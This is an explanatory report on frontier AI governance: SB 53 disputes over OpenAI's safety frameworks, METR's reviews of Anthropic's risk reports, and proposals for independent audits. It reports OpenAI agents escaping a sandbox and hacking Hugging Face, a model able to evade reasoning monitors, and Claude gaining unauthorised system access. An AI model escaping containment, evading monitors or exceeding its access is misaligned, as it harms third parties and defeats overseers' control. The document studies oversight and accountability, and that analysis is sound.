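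A company can also narrow a requirement just before it applies. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic said it would strengthen protections against such theft while preparing for the next security level. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

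Anyone can check such changes by comparing dated copies. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its policy online with a list of changes, and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores copies of many other companies' pages. A company's own summary of a revision is not enough, because it may omit important changes. In January 2024, OpenAI said it had rewritten its usage policies to make them clearer. *The Intercept* compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security uses fitted its mission.

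Comparing versions of a policy can show that a company weakened a promise, which is different from breaking it. If Anthropic never reached the point where its 2023 policy required a pause, it complied with that policy while it was in force. A scorer who looks only at the current text would miss the change and might raise the company's score, because a weaker promise is easier to keep.

One remedy is to score companies against a text that they can't edit alone, as the White House study did. Another such text is the set of commitments from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed there not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can still loosen the promise by raising them. California's SB 53 now requires large developers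 to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, but it doesn't prevent the changes.

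## OpenAI's safety frameworks under California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In three disputes since then, The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of failing to do so. Without inside access, it compared OpenAI's frameworks with the system cards OpenAI published for new models and, in one case, with an attack that had become public.

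### What the statute requires

The framework duties apply to a "large frontier developer". *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the full text, defines this as a company that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally. The law does not set capability thresholds or prescribe safeguards, so each company chooses the commitments it must keep.

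The company also has to:

- publish, when it deploys a new frontier model, a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, and the other steps it took to follow the framework (a system card can serve for this);
- publish a justification within 30 days if it materially changes the framework;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
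- avoid materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

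The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The codified text, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but only from the ban on misleading statements. A company that sincerely misread its own framework might therefore escape liability for what it said about its compliance, but not for failing to comply.

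### February: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's main safety document is its Preparedness Framework, which defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Days later, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that this rating required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

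Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers several protections, including one against misalignment when the company uses the model heavily for its own work. This protection is meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages research or hides what it can do.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company monitored internal use asynchronously, which means the monitoring could not stop a harmful action as it happened. It adds that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI thus came close to conceding that the safeguards in dispute were not in place.

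OpenAI wrote in the same card that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

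The disagreement can be written in two lines. Let *H* mean that the model is rated High in cybersecurity, *A* that it has long-range autonomy, and *S* that the safeguards are required. The two readings are

Midas Project: *H* ⇒ *S*

OpenAI: (*H* and *A*) ⇒ *S*

OpenAI had already decided to treat the model as High. The Midas Project interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards for any such model, while OpenAI interprets the requirement as depending on the model's autonomy.

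OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy. It relied on the judgement of internal experts and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. The system card contains evidence both for and against the model having such autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis, though OpenAI does not report how much human guidance the model had. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test run by the security company Irregular.

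OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cyber capability differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It rated the model High in cyber capability because it could not rule out that level. It also could not measure autonomy well, but there it took the lack of evidence as a reason to leave out the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

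Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. In the Midas Project analysis *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. OpenAI may well have meant what it now says it meant, but its clarification is weak evidence of that because OpenAI published it together with the release it excuses. SB 53 would have let OpenAI rewrite the clause before the release, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

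### July: whether an internal model was Critical

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026) describes the resulting dispute over whether OpenAI should already have stopped developing one of them.

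OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

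The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then broke into another company's systems. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought that on a plain reading they had crossed the threshold. He added that OpenAI might be able to argue otherwise, because nobody outside the company knew whether the flaws were severe enough to satisfy "all severity levels".

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review.

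The attack fits the second criterion for a Critical rating better than the first, since one break-in is little evidence about many systems. Applying the second criterion would still require judging whether Hugging Face was well defended and how general the models' goal was. OpenAI rated its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, Critical in September, so it believes models can reach that level, but the rating does not establish when OpenAI first had a model that qualified.

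The promise to halt is also weaker than Calvin's reading of it, which was that safeguards must be in place before development continues. Taken literally, the promise only requires OpenAI to have specified the standards, so the company could end a halt by writing them down.

It is less clear that breaking this promise would violate SB 53. In February, Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in California, and OpenAI did not dispute that in its reported reply. OpenAI then published a separate framework for legal purposes, and in July Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. A court might have to decide which parts of the Preparedness Framework still count under SB 53.

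The attack weakened OpenAI's February defence for later models. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of long-range autonomy. If they had that autonomy, the February clause would require the safeguards under either reading.

### September: the missing risk tiers

The separate document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI said it explains how the company's practices align with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

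*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI commits to assess each new model in four categories and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. The categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own mitigations.

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gives a tier in any category.

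OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

OpenAI's best argument is probably that its Preparedness ratings are the promised assessments under another name. That could work for cyber offence, where OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, but not for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project.

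In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could evade the monitors that read its reasoning when told to do so, but that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Readers still cannot tell from these results which tier OpenAI would assign, or which mitigations it would therefore have to apply.

If OpenAI never assigned the missing tiers, it did not follow its framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may have failed to publish the results of its assessments, which SB 53 separately requires. The allegation is weakest for harmful manipulation, which the statute's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover. The definition does cover loss of control, and there the allegation is the strongest of the three, because the promise is specific and anyone can confirm that the tier is missing.

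### How far the five disclosure types apply

The Android study's categories help separate the February dispute from the September one. If the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, the February case resembles an incorrect disclosure, because OpenAI stated one thing and did another. OpenAI's defence uses the word "ambiguous" to describe one rule with two possible meanings, but PoliCheck reserves that category for policies with two contradictory statements. The FTC's test for deception, which considers what a reasonable reader would understand, is better suited to a rule with two possible meanings.

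The September case resembles an omission in PoliCheck, which is a recorded transmission that no statement in the policy covers. The Midas Project, however, started with a promise and found no result in a later document. It had no equivalent of the recorded traffic, because nobody outside OpenAI observed whether the company carried out the assessment.

The analogy fails more generally because a safeguard is not a data flow:

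- An app developer can make its policy consistent by disclosing everything the app sends. A developer that openly describes a missing safeguard has still broken a promise to have one.
- A transmission either happens or doesn't. A safeguard can exist and be too weak, as OpenAI's asynchronous monitoring may have been.
- Many safety promises apply only once a model reaches a certain capability, and the developer runs the tests that decide whether it has. PoliCheck ignores conditions altogether.

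Vague wording in a safety framework can reduce what the company has to do, but in a privacy policy it doesn't change the recorded traffic.

### What a regulator could check

Someone with access to OpenAI's records could settle questions that a comparison of documents can't.

| Dispute | What the watchdog compared | What the records could show |
|---|---|---|
| February | The framework's wording and the system card | Whether earlier drafts and emails support OpenAI's reading; the autonomy test results |
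| July | The definition of Critical and public accounts of the attack | How the unreleased model scored before the attack; whether its development continued afterwards |
| September | The promised tiers and three system cards | Whether anyone assigned tiers, and on what date |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as based on a division of labour in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify the claims. The report also says California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. That decision matters because access to records helps most when a framework is specific enough to compare with them.

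The statute's provisions for verification are much less developed. The Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries of internal-use risks, which the public doesn't see, and companies must keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years. But SB 53 doesn't establish routine inspections or require an independent audit. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers (whom the law protects) and the Attorney General's suspicions. The disputes so far support this objection, since the public allegations came from a small non-profit and reached most people through *Fortune*.

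Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their report has some ties to the parties, as one author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

A new California bill, the Assure Act, would address the gap more directly by placing third-party safety auditors in major AI companies. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026).

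### What the state has done

By early December 2026, the California Attorney General's office had not publicly brought an SB 53 case against OpenAI over the wording of its framework or the missing tiers, though California has sued the company on other grounds. In February, the office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The July attack led to faster action. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and in late September subpoenaed OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta filed suit in November.

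The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, which may be one reason. The complaint still overlaps with the watchdog's case, because the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that other laws forbid, so a breach of SB 53 could still become relevant.

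Despite its legal powers, the state does not yet have full access to OpenAI's internal records. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is right, even a regulator may need a long court case to get the records that would settle these disputes.

### What a developer gains from a vague framework

When a developer writes a precise rule, breaches are easy to find. In August 2025, before SB 53 was in force, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a programming model that had scored 71.9%. Anyone could see the conflict by comparing the two numbers, though xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding.

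Google made a looser commitment, promising new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities" or a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test where the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied, and later that it had run additional ones. The increase looks material by any ordinary standard, but Google never said how large an increase would count as material.

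Anthropic separated its detailed promises from its legal ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the framework, because it commits the company to little. OpenAI now also has a legal document alongside its main framework, but OpenAI attached mitigations to its tiers, which is part of the reason the September allegation has any force.

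A developer can also benefit from keeping discretion over whether a model has crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its strict rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. The same pressure would apply to OpenAI's judgement about autonomy in February, whether or not it affected the result.

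The fines do little to offset these advantages. SB 53 does not define how to count violations. If a court counted every missing tier separately, three releases and four categories would make 12 violations, with a maximum penalty of $12 million. That is about 0.0016% of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher cites for OpenAI. Publicity and the risk of a wider lawsuit probably matter more than the fines.

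Developers have some legitimate reasons to leave parts of a safety framework unspecified. Capability tests go out of date quickly, and Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to fix the best standards. A company can also aim for a precise number if the framework sets one, and xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. But a developer can keep its tests flexible and still say who decides, by when, and what it will publish. Gallagher would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as in financial accounting, because an audit against a framework without specific commitments would prove very little.

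### New York, Illinois and the EU

SB 53 has become a model for other states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with laws in New York and Illinois that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that a published safety framework is one of four measures that recur in state bills and international rules. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, so disputes over what the wording of a company's framework means could arise there too.

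The EU's code of practice places similar duties on the companies that sign it. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both the code and SB 53. That is probably why the framework includes harmful manipulation, a risk that the code lists but California's definition leaves out. The missing tiers could therefore also become an issue in the EU, where the maximum fine is far larger than California's.

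Congress could override the state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that it do so but did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

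## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

SB 53 does not require an independent audit, so outsiders usually see a developer's internal evidence only when the developer invites them to. Anthropic has invited METR several times. METR is a non-profit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. In October 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but did not think Anthropic had made an adequate case for it.

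### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and describes the risks as of 15 July. It is 186 pages long and raised the risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The models that mattered most were Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall.

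Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely. Anthropic infers this from its earlier models, the way it trained the current ones, and its alignment tests.
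- If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. For severe misalignment that nobody had noticed, Anthropic considers this only "somewhat likely".

Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or might recognise tests more often. The report includes a review by Claude, but this review is not independent because the report assesses Claude models.

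### What METR could read and publish

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". METR had seen more a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which drew on unredacted drafts, other internal material and interviews with staff.

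Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept all its conclusions.

A veto can still distort what the public learns. Suppose an auditor writes ten reviews, five of them critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. The public would then see seven reviews, only two of them critical. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, and it allowed a critical review to be published in October, but readers can't tell how many reviews a company has blocked.

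### A low risk and an inadequate argument

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

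METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold each example, but the omissions made its safeguards look better.

METR could accept the conclusion without the argument because a catastrophe of this kind requires several things to go wrong together. Let *C* mean that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe covertly, *M* that it is misaligned enough to try, and *F* that the safeguards fail. Then

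P(catastrophe) = P(*C*) × P(*M* | *C*) × P(*F* | *C*, *M*).

If the first factor is small enough, the product is small whatever the other two are. The numbers below are invented, and neither Anthropic nor METR used them.

| | P(*M* given *C*) | P(*F* given *C* and *M*) | Risk if P(*C*) is 1% | Risk if P(*C*) is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reader who accepts the whole argument | 5% | 20% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
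| A reader who accepts only the claim about capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0.4% | 20% |

Both readers might call the risk low while the models are weak. Once the models become capable, the first reader puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 200 and the second at 1 in 5. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and is little reassurance about stronger ones.

The evidence on capabilities is also getting harder to collect. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident judgement would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. The tasks measured technical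 skill, which is only indirect evidence of whether a model could hide sabotage.

METR had also judged Anthropic's conclusion separately from its argument in an earlier review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development (R&D). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

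METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had likewise accepted in March that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, while calling several of the supporting claims weak. An auditor might keep endorsing a company's conclusion because it is right, or because the auditor is reluctant to disagree on the point that matters most. METR's detailed criticism is some evidence against reluctance, but only a case where the conclusion was wrong would test this properly.

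### Anthropic's response

Anthropic does not seem to have published a detailed reply to the October review. It had answered METR's 2025 review in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, where it largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis. METR had started the misalignment review before this arrangement and did not have the new access for it.

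In November, METR published the results of a separate assessment, conducted with greater access, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

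Readers can check little of the reasoning behind this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors. METR could still report that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

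Outside scrutiny had already helped Anthropic find one of its own mistakes. In July, the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a further search of roughly 481 million records, in which the company found no others as serious.

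### Auditing the model and auditing the company

METR tested a model in June and reviewed an argument about risk in October. Neither the tests nor the review was designed to establish whether Anthropic had followed its own safety framework, and establishing that requires different evidence.

| Subject of the audit | Example of a question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Can Mythos 5 automate weeks of research? | Test results |
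| A risk argument | Do Anthropic's claims support a rating of "low"? | The report and the data behind it |
| A company's compliance | Did staff complete every review that the framework requires before using a new model internally? | Dated records, system logs and interviews |

A favourable model test is poor evidence that a company followed its own rules, because it can break them and still have a harmless model. Compliance is also poor evidence that a model is safe, since the rules may be weak.

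*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Homewood, Williams and colleagues, proposes that an independent party assess whether an AI company is keeping to its safety framework. They argue that these reviews could improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but could also create security risks, cost money and damage the company's reputation. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in, for example, who reviews the company, what the reviewer can read and how much the public learns.

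As with privacy policies, the date of the text matters. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research between its two 2026 risk reports, so whether the models had crossed it could depend on which version is used.

Problems in practice can last a long time if nobody looks for them. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had for eleven months overlooked a gap in one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous requests. An inspection published in October 2026 found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then widened its coverage, as Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes.

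### What makes an audit informative

The most detailed proposals for such audits come from AVERI, a non-profit. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start with the lowest of AVERI's four assurance levels, and the most advanced developers to move up to the second soon.

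In its October review, METR read an internal safety document, as auditors do at the second level, but did none of the testing that even the lowest level involves, so the review fits neither level neatly. Three of METR's engagements in the autumn of 2026 show how much the terms can vary at a single company. The September engagement was a preliminary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026).

| Published | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
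|---|---|---|
| September: evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days of testing | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| October: review of the misalignment section | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| November: assessment of research acceleration | A private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information, though METR could say that it had |

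METR had far more evidence for its November assessment than for its October review, but it had to leave more out of what it published. Readers can follow most of the reasoning in the October review and know that it rests on one document, whereas for the November assessment they have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. The November assessment is still probably more useful for a high-level answer about risk, because a company can choose what goes into a single document.

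In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's case for focusing audits on whole companies instead of individual models. A model can do harm inside a company before its release, and a test of the released product would not cover that. An audit of the whole company would also include its security, its computing hardware and how managers make safety decisions.

AI audit findings go out of date quickly. METR's October review came out 97 days after the date it describes, and by then METR had already evaluated a newer model, Mythos 5.1. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they stop being true. They would combine periodic deep audits with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and with automated monitoring of things that change daily. Attestable audits, which use protected hardware to show which model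 was tested, could help with the automated monitoring.

METR's independence is harder to assess. It did the September evaluation under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) nevertheless argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for accountants.

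People also move between the two organisations. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced in September that he was about to join METR, two weeks after leaving Anthropic. He knows how the company works and left with serious concerns about the industry, which could make him a demanding auditor. But he might also have to judge former colleagues, or safeguards he helped to build. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. A simple version would keep new staff off audits of their former employer for a year or two.

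AVERI also has ties to the AI industry. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, it had raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from employees of leading AI companies and from the AI Underwriting Company. Two of the paper's authors work for that company, and three work for METR, which would benefit if audits became standard.

### Objections, and what financial auditing suggests

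One practical objection to AI audits is their cost, which would be a greater burden for small developers than for large ones. AVERI expects the most thorough audits to cost several million dollars a year, which is little compared with a frontier developer's other spending. The largest listed companies already pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year. The United States dealt with a similar problem in accounting by exempting smaller listed companies from an expensive audit of their internal financial controls.

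Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. Financial auditors routinely read confidential contracts and bank records, so confidentiality alone does not prevent an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI companies, such as letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. The board, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would receive a shorter one. But investors can read the accounts an auditor has approved, and accounting rules define each figure, whereas much of Anthropic's argument and evidence is secret, and there is no agreed standard for when a risk counts as "low".

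Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that standards can develop. Her objection applies strongly to reviews of risk arguments but much less to compliance reviews, because an auditor can establish whether a company ran a promised test even if experts disagree about what the result means.

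Few people are qualified to do this work. METR's team at Anthropic has six members, and AVERI was raising money for a staff of 14. Brundage and colleagues propose a training and accreditation programme, which would help eventually. But a shortage can persist even in a mature profession such as financial auditing, where only four firms audit most of the world's largest companies. A regulator may hesitate to punish one of them severely if losing it would leave clients with even less choice.

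The oldest objection is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts in accounts that Andersen had approved. In 2002, Congress barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its board. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

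These reforms have not made auditors reliable. In 2023, the PCAOB found that in 46% of the audits it inspected, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB chooses many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An unsupported opinion can also be correct, as METR thought Anthropic's was. In Germany, EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for about a decade before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

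Changing who pays auditors can make a large difference. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory hired its own auditor. For some factories, the experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

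METR already does some of its work without a fee, but it still needs Anthropic's permission for access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. A listed American company can dismiss its auditor, but it has to tell investors within four business days and hire another. A similar rule for AI companies would give them more reason not to end an evaluator's access, even if they still chose whom to admit. Insurers and government buyers could also require an audit before doing business with a company, as AVERI proposes, so that a company refusing one would lose insurance or government contracts as well as goodwill.

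## OpenAI's statements on monitored testing and the attack on Hugging Face

METR can examine only what a company agrees to show it. In July 2026, outsiders learned about OpenAI's internal testing without the company's agreement, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The attack provided evidence about whether OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents during experiments, which outsiders could not determine by testing its released models or reading its system cards.

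### What OpenAI had told the public

OpenAI's February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex described only asynchronous monitoring of internal use. In his complaint of 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI also gave the public much stronger assurances: that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes (isolated test environments) strong enough to contain the models. He paraphrases these assurances in his introduction, so anyone comparing them with the facts would need the exact wording and dates.

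On 21 July, after the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had escaped from a test environment, and wrote in the same post that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day earlier OpenAI had described a separate escape, in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI had paused that model.

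### Who noticed the attack, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own security system, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events and attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible.

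OpenAI gave its side of the chronology on 26 August, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission | OpenAI, in August |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opened an incident after agents caused an outage, made repairs, and let testing resume | OpenAI, in August |
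| 9–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected their activity to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | OpenAI |

OpenAI's first warning came almost eight weeks before the alert that led it to discover the attack. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' communication or understand its significance. No outsider could have known about any of this in June, because the agents had not yet harmed anyone who would report it.

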